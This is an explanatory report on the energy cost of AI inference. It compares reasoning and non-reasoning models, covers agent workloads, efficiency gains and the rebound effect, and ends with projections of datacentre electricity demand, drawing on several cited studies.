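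Researchers could test this properly with open models. For example, they could compare Olmo 3's instruction and reasoning versions at equal lengths without having to guess whether the two share a base model.

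## The energy cost of a reasoning model's answer

An ordinary chatbot answer uses about 0.3 watt-hours of datacentre energy, and recent estimates for the main commercial services agree to within a factor of two. A reasoning model's answer usually uses several watt-hours, and a task given to a coding agent can use tens or hundreds. The agent figures are the least certain, because no company has published measurements for its agents.

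### How chips serve many users at once

A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. The model then generates the answer one token at a time.

Attention also needs some intermediate results for every earlier token. The chip stores these results, known as keys and values, in a KV cache so that it does not have to recompute them. The cache grows with every token the model reads or writes:

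cache per token = 2 × layers × numbers in each key or value × bytes per number

The keys and values take up about 0.26 megabytes per token in a model with 64 layers, 1,024 numbers in each key or value, and two bytes per number. That comes to about 0.18 gigabytes for a text of 700 tokens and 1.8 gigabytes for one of 7,000.

Serving software saves energy by running many users' requests together in a batch, so that they share each fetch of the parameters from memory. As soon as one request finishes, the software puts another in its place. But each request has its own cache, which the chip must read for every new token, and batching does not reduce the energy used for those reads. The caches also limit the size of the batch. If the chip in this example has 100 gigabytes free after loading the parameters, it can hold the caches for 380 requests of 1,000 tokens each, or 38 requests of 10,000.

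Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this energy cost in *Where Do the Joules Go?* using Qwen 3 32B, an open model that can either reason or answer directly. They ran it on one Nvidia B200 and counted only the energy the chip used, in joules (3,600 joules make one watt-hour).

| | Chat, reasoning off | Hard problems, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 627 tokens | 7,035 tokens |
| Largest batch | 512 requests | 128 requests |
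| Energy per token, largest batch | 0.151 J | 0.312 J |
| Energy per token, batch of 128 | 0.209 J | 0.312 J |
| Energy per answer | 95 J (0.03 Wh) | 2,192 J (0.61 Wh) |

The reasoned answers were 11 times as long but used 23 times as much energy, because each token used about twice as much. At the same batch size, each token in the longer answers used 1.5 times as much energy. The rest of the per-token difference came from running the longer answers in a smaller batch.

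### The same models with reasoning on and off

Chung and colleagues compared different kinds of questions, so their ratio does not measure how much energy reasoning adds to the same question. The best evidence on that is Yang and Armour's *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). They tested 86 open-weight models and variants, with 0.8 to 400 billion parameters, on hardware ranging from a desktop graphics card to a server with eight H100s. Their seven benchmarks covered knowledge, science, mathematics, programming, tool use and following instructions.

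Yang and Armour imitated a busy service by always sending more requests than the software could accept at once. They read the chips' power sensors and left out the start and end of each run, when the batches were not full. Their figures exclude the energy used by the rest of the server and by cooling.

In 44 cases, the same model ran on the same hardware with reasoning off and then on. Reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average. It raised the average benchmark score by a median of 4.5 points out of 100, but the score fell in eight cases.

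The benefit varied much more between model families than the hardware could explain. Nvidia's Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points, Z.ai's GLM models gained 12.0, and Alibaba's Qwen models lost 0.7. All eight pairs that scored lower were Qwen models. Models that already did well without reasoning tended to gain less from it.

The highest scores always came from models with reasoning on. But in each of the three size classes, at least one model without reasoning came within five points of the top score while using between a sixth and a quarter of the energy. With reasoning on, IBM's Granite 4.2 30B used 27 times as much energy as Google's Gemma 4 26B did without it, yet scored lower (77.6 versus 79.5). Gemma activates about 4 billion parameters per token, while Granite uses all 30 billion.

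The number of tokens is therefore an imperfect guide to energy use. When Yang and Armour compared pairs of models, the model that generated more tokens used less energy in 18–24% of cases.

### Output limits and late tokens

Yang and Armour capped answers at 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, depending on the benchmark, and counted an answer as wrong if the model reached the cap before giving a result. With reasoning on, 17% of requests reached the cap, compared with 3% with reasoning off.

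The caps probably explain much of Qwen's low scores. In the four Qwen cases with the largest losses, between 25% and 62% of requests reached the cap. If the unfinished answers had been right as often as the finished ones, those models would have scored 78 to 88. This assumption is optimistic because models tend to write the most on the hardest questions. The caps also limited energy use, so reasoning without them would have used more than 3.7 times as much energy.

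Yang and Armour then reran four reasoning models with caps of up to 128,000 tokens. Raising the cap beyond 32,000 increased scores on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition by 7 to 25 points and took 1.1 to 6.1 times as much energy. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from last of the four to first. With the last doubling of the cap, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning used 1 more watt-hour per run of the test for each AIME point it gained, while GLM-5.3-Flash used 239.

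The last 8,000 tokens of output took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy per token as the first 8,000. As the caches grew, the hardware had room for only 19–37% as many requests at once, and its output fell to 19–46% of its initial speed. Its power draw fell much less, to 78–94% of its initial level. A chip that draws 90% as much power but generates 30% as many tokens per second uses three times as much energy per token.

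A commercial service mixes long and short answers in the same batch, so the rise may be less sharp there. The long answers still take up memory that other requests could have used.

### What batching and lower precision save

Yang and Armour also ran seven model configurations on the server with eight H100s, handling one request at a time. Energy per token averaged 6.6 times its level under heavy load and reached 18.5 times in the worst case. The server generated an eleventh as many tokens per second but still drew two thirds as much power.

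Larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of three to five in the tests by Chung and colleagues. The saving levels off once the chips are fully busy, and each user waits longer for every token, so a company that wants fast replies has to give up some of the saving. Adding chips sometimes reduces energy use. In one set-up, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B could serve only 64 requests at once on one chip but 2,048 on two, and it used less energy in total on two.

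Storing parameters as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones halves the memory they occupy and lets chips calculate faster. Across 28 pairs, Yang and Armour found that this cut energy use by 27%, with a median score change of only −0.15 points. The saving depends on processing many requests at once, because converting between number formats takes extra work. Chung and colleagues found that the 8-bit versions used 13–56% more energy in all seven comparisons with 8 to 16 simultaneous requests, but less energy in 11 of the 12 comparisons with 65 to 256.

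### Longer reasoning or a larger model

A developer can get better answers by making a model reason for longer or by using a bigger model, and both take energy. *The Energy Cost of Reasoning* (Jin, Wei and Brooks, 2025) compares these approaches using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. At each size, it tests an ordinary version and one that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its R1 model.

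Reasoning models clearly outperformed ordinary models in mathematics. On a set of 500 competition problems, the smallest reasoning model got 83.2% right and used 135 watt-hours for the whole test, while the largest ordinary model got 45.7% right and used 425 watt-hours. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of reasoning, because the ordinary models had not had comparable post-training and typically wrote only about 200 tokens.

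In programming, reasoning was the better choice only at higher levels of accuracy. Moving from the 1.5-billion-parameter model to the ordinary 7-billion one raised accuracy by about 17 points and reduced energy per question by 40%. Adding reasoning to the small model gave a similar gain in accuracy but increased energy per question by 57%. In the worst case, on a set of short programming exercises, reasoning multiplied the 7-billion model's energy use by 97. On common-sense questions, it brought little benefit and sometimes lowered accuracy.

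Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2025), in *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies*, found the opposite with Meta's Llama models. Prompting a 1-billion-parameter model to reason step by step multiplied its energy use by 120 to 150. An 8-billion-parameter model that answered directly was more accurate and used only 35–65% more energy than the small model did without reasoning.

Differences between the two experiments explain much of the conflict. Wilhelm and colleagues used a model that was prompted to reason, while Jin and colleagues used models trained to do it. The direct answers in the Llama test were single letters, so almost any written reasoning would have seemed energy-intensive by comparison. Longer reasoning can use less energy than a larger model, but the evidence for this is limited to trained reasoning models on problems that need several steps.

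### Estimates for commercial chatbots

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 energy estimates, contains only one measurement of a large commercial chatbot, published by Google in 2025. Elsworth and colleagues at Google found that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, including the energy for servers, idle machines and cooling. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours of this.

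The other estimates are close. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours but did not give a method. Epoch AI's calculation, described earlier, gives 0.3. Bahi counts five such estimates for standard chat services, all between 0.24 and 0.42. A widely quoted 2023 estimate of 3 watt-hours assumed less efficient chips and answers of 2,000 tokens, about four times the length Epoch AI assumed.

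Long prompts use more energy even when the answer is short. Epoch AI estimates about 2.5 watt-hours for a prompt of 10,000 tokens and almost 40 watt-hours for one of 100,000, though better software could reduce both.

Microsoft researchers have made the most detailed estimate that covers reasoning. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, used published speeds for open models on H100 servers and the formula

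energy = PUE × server power × tokens written ÷ tokens per second

For example, a server that draws 7.1 kilowatts and generates 2,300 tokens per second, at a site with a PUE of 1.2, uses 0.31 watt-hours to generate 300 tokens. The study's median for models with more than 200 billion parameters is also 0.31 watt-hours per query, and half of its simulated queries use between 0.16 and 0.60 watt-hours. Microsoft's summary of the 2026 journal version gives the same figures.

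When the median answer was raised from 300 tokens to 5,000 to represent reasoning, the estimated median energy rose to 3.91 watt-hours per query, with half of the queries between 2.15 and 7.05. This estimate is probably too low for the longest answers, because it used speed data only up to 4,000 tokens and assumed no further slowdown, whereas Yang and Armour measured a large one.

Multiplying the median by the number of queries also underestimates total energy use. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that a billion ordinary queries would use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or an average of 0.73 watt-hours each. This is more than twice the median because some answers are very long and the total includes idle servers and networking. If a tenth of the queries needed long reasoning, the total would be 1.7 gigawatt-hours, and those queries would use about 60% of it.

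Bahi's reference value for a reasoned answer is 4.7 watt-hours, with a range of 1.1 to 34. Nine of the ten estimates behind it come from one modelling study, so the evidence is weaker than the number of estimates suggests. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites a figure from that kind of modelling of 33.8 watt-hours for a GPT-5 query with 10,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens. That is about 80 joules per output token. Yang and Armour measured 33 joules per token at the chips for a dense 70-billion-parameter model serving one user at a time, which is already a very inefficient way to run a model. The GPT-5 figure therefore seems too high unless it includes a lot of hidden reasoning.

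### Why some reported ratios are much larger

In December 2025, the AI Energy Score project, led by researchers at Hugging Face and Salesforce, published tests of reasoning models. Bloomberg Government's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025) reported that reasoning models used 100 times as much energy as other models on average. A day later, Metz and Bass's *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff* (2025) put the figure at 30 times, apparently as a correction.

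Some individual ratios on the project's leaderboard are even larger. AI Energy Score lists 29 watt-hours per 1,000 queries for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 9,462 for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, about 330 times as much.

The project ran one request at a time, which makes every figure higher than it would be in a commercial service. Hugging Face acknowledges that batching and lower precision would improve efficiency. But this raises the energy of both short and long answers, so running requests singly cannot explain the ratio. Batching would tend to widen the gap, since short answers allow larger batches. Differences in what was measured do not explain the ratio either, because AI Energy Score and Yang and Armour both count only the chips' energy.

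The most likely explanation is that the project compared long reasoning with ordinary answers of only a few words. Phi-4's figure works out to about 100 joules per answer. Yang and Armour measured roughly 10 joules per token for a model of similar active size serving one request. At that rate, Phi-4 would have written about ten tokens per answer and its reasoning version about 3,400. These estimates are rough because the hardware differed.

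The tests may also have differed in other ways. A version of Google's Gemma 3 4B that had only been pretrained appears in two of the leaderboard's lists, at 34 and 11,811 watt-hours. It has no reasoning mode, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps a higher limit on output.

| Source | What it compares | Requests at once | Energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Armour | Same model and questions, reasoning on or off | As many as possible | 3.7 |
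| Jin and colleagues | Reasoning and ordinary versions of the same models | 16 | 3.7 in mathematics, 10.4 in programming |
| Oviedo and colleagues | Long and ordinary queries, modelled | Many | 13 |
| Chung and colleagues | Hard problems with reasoning, chat without | As many as possible | 25 |
| Metz and Bass, on AI Energy Score | Reasoning models and other models | 1 | 30 |

The ratio of 3.7 is most relevant to a user deciding whether to turn on reasoning for a given question, while 13 and 25 are more relevant to a company whose customers move from casual chat to hard problems.

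The measurement boundary matters more for absolute figures. Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours falls to 0.10 if the company counts only active chips and uses data from busy machines at its most efficient sites. The boundary can even change comparisons between chips. In Yang and Armour's tests, Nvidia's small GB10 used 39% less energy than a large workstation card when only the graphics processor was counted, but 3% more when the rest of the GB10's package was included.

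### Agent tasks

Agents use far more tokens than chatbots do. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) puts the difference at orders of magnitude for coding tasks, even compared with reasoning. Most of these tokens are ones the model has already processed, because the agent's software sends the whole conversation back to the model after every step. If each of k steps adds a tokens, the model rereads

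a × k(k − 1)/2

tokens in all. With 50 steps of 2,000 tokens each, the conversation ends up 100,000 tokens long, but the model has reread 2.45 million. Twice as many steps would mean about four times as much rereading.

Services avoid most of the repeated work by keeping the KV cache between an agent's steps, so the model can skip prefill for the old text. The chip still has to read the cache for every new token. The main uncertainty about agents' energy use is how much energy these reads take.

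*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) studied ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The 752 tasks involved almost a billion tokens, 94.8% of which were reread from the cache. The model reread about 260 tokens for each one it wrote.

The researchers estimated the energy in two ways. A standard calculator that counts only output tokens gave 10 kWh, or 13 watt-hours per task. Their own method, which adds the energy used to read the cache, gave about 250 kWh, or 330 watt-hours per task. Cache reading accounts for about 90% of the higher estimate, and they had checked their formula only on requests with 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens. They consider this estimate to be at or towards the high end of the plausible range.

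A third estimate, between the other two, uses energy factors by the analyst Simon Couch that are included in Bahi's database: 1,950 watt-hours per million tokens written, 390 per million new tokens read and 39 per million reread from the cache. For the same ten weeks of work, these factors give about 63 kWh, or 83 watt-hours per task. Bahi puts a typical delegated task at 150 watt-hours, with a range of 60 to 290, based on one person's usage, but none of these figures was measured with a power meter.

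Small agents can use much less energy. In *AgentStop* (2026), an agent with about 3 billion active parameters, running on a consumer device, used around 3 watt-hours on each software bug it failed to fix. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) finds that more complex agent set-ups generally use more energy.

Users can also save energy by starting a new conversation for each task. Vartziotis and colleagues calculate that this would have cut their higher estimate by about 60%. The real saving would be smaller, because the agent would sometimes have to find the same information again.

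### From tokens to watt-hours

The rules above are enough for a rough estimate of the energy used in all three kinds of use with the same model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o uses 0.3 watt-hours to write 500 tokens, or about 2.1 joules per token.

Based on Couch's figures, reading a new token takes a fifth as much energy as writing one, and rereading a cached token takes a fiftieth. The calculation doubles the energy per token for the reasoned answer because Chung and colleagues found that increase for Qwen. The agent takes 50 steps, writing 400 tokens and reading 1,600 new ones in each.

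| | New tokens read | Tokens reread | Tokens written | Datacentre energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 100 | 0 | 500 | 0.3 Wh |
| Reasoned answer | 100 | 0 | 7,000 | 8 Wh |
| Agent task | 80,000 | 2.45 million | 20,000 | 51 Wh |

The agent uses 12 watt-hours for writing, 10 for reading new text and 29 for rereading. The rereading figure is the least certain. It assumes that a cached token takes 10% as much energy as a new one, but Bahi reports that another analyst, Zeke Hausfather, varied this share from 1% to 25%. Over that range, the whole task would use about 25 to 95 watt-hours. Doubling the number of steps from 50 to 100 more than triples the central estimate, to 162 watt-hours.

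## Why efficiency gains have not reduced total use

The energy needed for any given AI task has fallen quickly, but total use has kept rising because people run more tasks and harder ones. The energy that a service uses to answer its users is the product of four numbers:

total inference energy = users × tasks per user × tokens per task × energy per token

"Tokens" here means the tokens the model writes. The last factor includes the energy for reading prompts and cached text.

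| Factor | What lowers it | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Little so far | Wider adoption |
| Tasks per user | Little so far | New uses, and software that sends requests by itself |
| Tokens per task | More concise reasoning | Longer reasoning, agents |
| Energy per token | Better chips, smaller models, better serving software | Larger models, longer texts |

The last two factors fall for a fixed task but rise when users switch to a more demanding one. Suppose a service answers ten million short questions a day at 0.3 watt-hours each, or 3 megawatt-hours. Over the next year, the energy needed for every kind of task falls by two-thirds, but users start giving one task in ten to an agent like the one in the last example, which used 51 watt-hours. The nine million short questions now take 0.9 megawatt-hours, and the million agent tasks, at 17 watt-hours each, take 17 megawatt-hours.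 The total is about six times as high, although the number of users and tasks has not changed.

### How much more efficient training has become

Better chips use less energy per FLOP. Better methods and data reduce the FLOP needed for a given result, a gain researchers call algorithmic progress. Estimates of this gain range from about 2 to 60 times a year, largely because they measure different things.

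In the best-known estimate, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared hundreds of language models and found that the training compute needed for a set level of performance had fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year, or 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain that reduction by removing improvements from a small modern model. The improvements they tested reduced compute by less than 10× combined, and they estimated that others from the literature added a further reduction of less than 10×, which left most of the 22,000× unexplained.

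Much of the missing gain appeared only at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth of the compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. If that trend continues up to the training runs of 2023, the switch reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350. Adding the Chinchilla correction and the smaller improvements brings the total to a factor of 3,360, or 2.1 a year. These estimates extrapolate very far from the experiments, whose largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters.

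If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of what looks like steady invention is the growing benefit of a few old discoveries. The measured rate of progress then depends on the architecture used as the baseline. For a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, they find progress of 63% a year relative to LSTMs and zero relative to ordinary transformers.

Davidson doubts that growth in compute inflates companies' own estimates of their efficiency gains much, because he thinks they probably measure their progress every few months. In his invented example, which covers a year, a developer's training run grows from 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the estimated gain is about 3.3×. At the old size, the new methods give a gain of only 2.5×. The estimate is inflated, but far less than it would be over a decade.

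Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked from test scores. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and fitted

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

One estimate models capability as k × ln(compute) + b. It derives k from three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and treats any rise in b as algorithmic progress. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year among leading models, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year. This factor is very sensitive to k, and its plausible range is 1 to 50.

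A LessWrong analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 found much higher rates of efficiency gain, but only for matching existing capabilities. For each score, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with record-low training compute. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median score and almost 60-fold in a weighted average, with individual scores ranging from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Developers who are catching up can train on a stronger model's output, a method called distillation, and their total doesn't include the compute used for the stronger model. Later models also reason for longer, which moves some of the compute from training to use.

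Estimates that agree may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, points out that the rate of about 3 times a year in *The Price of Progress* applies to running models, not training them, and attributes most of it to distillation. For training, the post compares GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent model that matches it for $73. That is a 600-fold saving in seven years, or 2.5 times a year, and the post attributes a factor of about six to cheaper hardware.

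Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools one estimate for inference with three for training.

| Source | Improvement per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8× | Training compute for a set performance |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | The same, rebuilt from experiments |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× (1–50×) | Training compute for a capability score |
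| LessWrong analysis | 16–60× | Training compute to catch up with a known score |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | Inference compute for a set score |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× (1.5–7.5×) | Four estimates pooled |

The high rates describe cheap successors to existing models. A rate of 2 to 6 is more realistic for a developer trying to build a model better than any that exists, and the largest training runs have grown at about that rate or faster.

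### Whether the cost of reasoning lasts

Researchers disagree about whether reasoning models will stay expensive to run. Ord notes in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that reasoning training let a Claude model effectively use reasoning chains up to 30 times as long. A developer can spread the cost of training over more customers, but it pays for the longer chains every time the model is used.

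Denain replied for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In the FrontierMath comparison described earlier, the newer model needed about a ninth as many tokens, but each token cost more, so the dollar cost fell only about threefold in eight months. That is still equivalent to about fivefold a year. If the cost fell tenfold each year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

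Denain cautions that models may need a minimum size to work well as agents, that heavily distilled models tend to be more brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their abilities. These are good reasons to expect the cost to fall more slowly in practice than in tests, but they do not mean it will stay at its current level.

Both arguments can be right if users keep moving to harder tasks. Suppose each harder kind of task costs ten times as much as the one before, and the cost of any given task falls by a factor of five each year.

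| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | $1.00 | $0.20 | $0.04 |
| Harder task | $10 | $2 | $0.40 |
| Hardest task | $100 | $20 | $4 |

Although every task becomes cheaper, someone who moves down a row to a harder task each year pays $1, then $2, then $4. They would soon pay almost nothing if they kept doing the easy task.

*The Price of Progress* finds that the price of reaching a fixed test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and November 2025, while the price of running the best available model on the same tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that the token prices of cheap models halve about every 1.1 years, but flagship prices have no clear trend because reasoning models cost 31.5 times as much as others on average.

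Many business customers use lower prices to buy better models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, reports that the price of a given level of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold. But Fradkin said in a 2025 talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab that the average price customers pay, weighted by use, had stayed fairly flat. That is because the median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, according to a passage from the journal article reproduced in the blog post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

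Denain's figures are therefore the better guide to what today's tasks will cost in a few years. But total energy use depends on what people run, and so far they have kept choosing more demanding models.

### The rebound effect

Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect. In 1865, William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased coal consumption, because they made coal worth burning for more purposes. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes his general rule that "new modes of economy will lead to an increase of consumption".

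A direct rebound has two conditions, according to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025): an improvement in efficiency, and demand that responds to it. For the total to rise, the response has to be large. Use must grow by a larger factor than the cost of each task falls:

change in total = growth in use ÷ fall in cost per task

If the energy used per task falls to a fifth and the number of tasks rises eightfold, total energy use rises to 1.6 times its earlier level. If the number of tasks only triples, the total falls to 0.6 times its earlier level, so the extra use cancels only part of the saving.

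The rule also applies to energy, with energy per task in place of cost. Price and energy per task can fall at different rates, because a company can also cut prices by accepting a smaller profit. If the price of a task falls fivefold but its energy use falls only threefold, an eightfold rise in the number of tasks multiplies total energy use by about 2.7.

The usual measure of this response is price elasticity, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If elasticity is above one, a price cut raises total spending. The eightfold example implies an elasticity of about 1.3. In the working paper behind the journal article, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimate short-run elasticities just above one and see limited scope for the Jevons paradox. With an elasticity of 1.1, a fivefold price cut would raise use 5.9-fold but total spending by only 17%. However,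 short-run estimates leave out uses that take years to develop.

*State of AI* (2026), the study of OpenRouter traffic by Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, finds an even weaker relationship between price and use. Models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5–0.7% more. But the study compares different models, and the expensive ones are often better, so it is poor evidence of how use would change if one model became cheaper.

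Efficiency gains can offset most of the growth in use and still leave total energy use higher than before. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports that the workload of datacentres in general rose by 340% while their energy use rose by only 20–70%, so energy per unit of work must have fallen by a factor of 2.6 to 3.7.

### Why developers reinvest their training savings

A developer that finds a method three times as efficient could train last year's model with a third of the compute, but it has little reason to settle for that model. Competitors will soon offer the same capability at a fraction of the price, so a developer that doesn't improve its model will struggle to keep its customers. It has usually paid for its chips already, and using all of them with the new method would lower the reducible loss by about 18%, according to the corrected Chinchilla formula.

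Developers have reused the compute that better methods saved and added much more. If methods became three times as efficient each year while the compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold, the combined effect was like a 15-fold annual increase in compute with the original methods.

Developers also use the compute they save to run experiments. If a test run needs a third as much compute, the same chips can run three times as many tests, or bigger ones. According to Gundlach and colleagues, developers may not discover how much a method helps until they try it at scale, which is a reason to run bigger tests. Spare capacity can also run AI agents that do research. In Tadepalli's model, more efficient inference has the same effect as increasing the number of automated researchers, because the same chips can do the work of more of them.

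Training models more efficiently does not necessarily reduce a company's total use of compute. Anthropic, for example, trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, but Epoch AI estimates that its spending on compute and infrastructure grew from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Much of that spending pays for serving customers, so the figures do not measure how much of the savings went back into research.

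### Token demand and the capacity to meet it

Providers now process about ten times as many tokens each year as the year before. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites Google's figure of 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products and an estimate by the publication Exponential View of about 5 billion a second for all providers, both up about tenfold in a year. Weekly traffic on OpenRouter rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion by October 2026, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). This is about a 35-fold increase per year, though some of that growth may come from customers switching to OpenRouter from other services.

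Energy use has probably grown much more slowly than these token counts. A token from a small model writing a search summary counts the same as one from a large model working as an agent. Google's figure also very likely includes tokens that models read as well as those they write, and reading a token takes less energy.

To compare demand with supply, Epoch AI estimated how fast the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch calculated the time needed for arithmetic and for moving data, then adjusted the result to match 111 real tests of a nearly identical model.

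| Tokens read per request | Tokens written per request | World capacity (tokens written per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 1,000 | 500 million |

Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and text length, about a third as fast as token counts have been growing.

It then estimated that if every programmer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple can, they would together need between 200 million and 4 billion written tokens a second. The chips could easily supply that for short requests but might not be able to for the longest ones, which are typical of agents. So the evidence for a shortage is strongest for agent work with large models. The comparison is rough because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind today's traffic are, and better small models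 could take over some of the work.

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore handle about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Better serving software probably contributed, as did memory bandwidth, which has grown faster than computing speed and matters most for long texts.

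If token use grows tenfold while compute grows 2.6-fold, each unit of compute has to process 3.8 times as many tokens. The 1.8-fold improvement accounts for only part of that increase. The rest would have to come from smaller models or a larger share of chips used for inference.

When demand exceeds supply, efficiency gains do little to reduce electricity use. A company that halves the chip time for each request can use the time saved to serve customers who were waiting. Its chips do more work, but its electricity use still depends mainly on how many of them it runs. Anthropic has lowered usage limits at peak hours and encouraged customers to work at other times, which suggests that it had more demand than it could serve.

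### Price, quality and competition

Lower costs increase AI use through the rebound effect, but people also use AI more because it has improved. Researchers cannot easily separate the two causes, because companies rarely make an existing model cheaper. *The Price of Progress* found only one closed model in its data whose price changed after launch. Price cuts usually come with a new model, which is often better as well.

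Competition increased at the same time. Du finds a break in the price trend in May 2024 and interprets this to mean that competition replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices. A statistical test can show that a trend changed but not why. OpenAI released GPT-4o that month at between a sixth and a quarter of GPT-4's launch price, so a better model, a lower price and stronger competition coincided.

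*The Price of Progress* separates the causes of the price decline by comparing open models with the full set. Any company can sell access to an open model, which should keep its price close to the cost of running it. A faster decline in the full set therefore suggests shrinking profit margins. Its regressions imply these annual factors:

| Cause of the price decline | GPQA Diamond (science) | OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) |
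|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Competition | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Total | 5.3× | 11.7× |

The ranges are wide, and for mathematics the total could be anywhere from 5 to 26, but the distinction matters for electricity use. A smaller profit margin saves no energy, so any extra use it encourages adds fully to total electricity use.

How much of the growth in use the rebound effect seems to explain also depends on which price is used. If elasticity is 1.1 and the price of a fixed capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, use should grow 6- to 13-fold, close to the tenfold growth in tokens. But the average price customers paid was fairly flat, so by that measure lower prices explain almost none of the growth.

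The price per token hardly matters to many individual users because they pay a flat monthly fee. The main subscriptions have mostly kept the same price while their models have improved. Subscribers pay nothing extra for another question until they reach their usage limit, so better answers alone may lead them to ask more.

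## Electricity demand and the limits to growth

The world's datacentres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 and may use about 1,000 by 2030. AI facilities account for most of the expected increase. Companies want to build faster, but they are short of grid connections, memory chips and, increasingly, money.

### How much datacentres use

These totals come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics and projections. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which the IEA published in 2026, puts datacentres' electricity use at 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% in a year. That was 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh used worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*.

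The agency has changed its projection for 2030 very little. In April 2025 it expected 945 TWh, slightly more than Japan's total consumption, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). In early 2026 it expected 950 TWh, or about 3% of world demand. Its *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, raised this to roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). This latest figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which is based on policies governments have already set out.

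Much of the extra electricity will come from fossil fuels. The IEA expects natural gas to supply around 60% of the electricity for American datacentres in 2030, and coal to supply nearly half for AI datacentres in China, while renewables should supply around 70% in the European Union (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*).

### How much of the total is AI

Electricity use by what the IEA calls "AI-focused" datacentres rose 50% in 2025, and the agency expects it to triple by 2030. Press accounts of the November outlook disagree about whether AI facilities account for three quarters of the increase in electricity use, as Asianet Newsable reports, or three quarters of new investment, as 东方财富网's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese news report, says.

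The first reading fits the agency's other figures. If AI sites account for three quarters of a rise from 485 to 950 TWh, their consumption grows by about 350 TWh. If that growth triples their consumption, they used about 175 TWh in 2025, or 36% of the total. They would then account for 58 of the 70 TWh that datacentres added that year, which is plausible.

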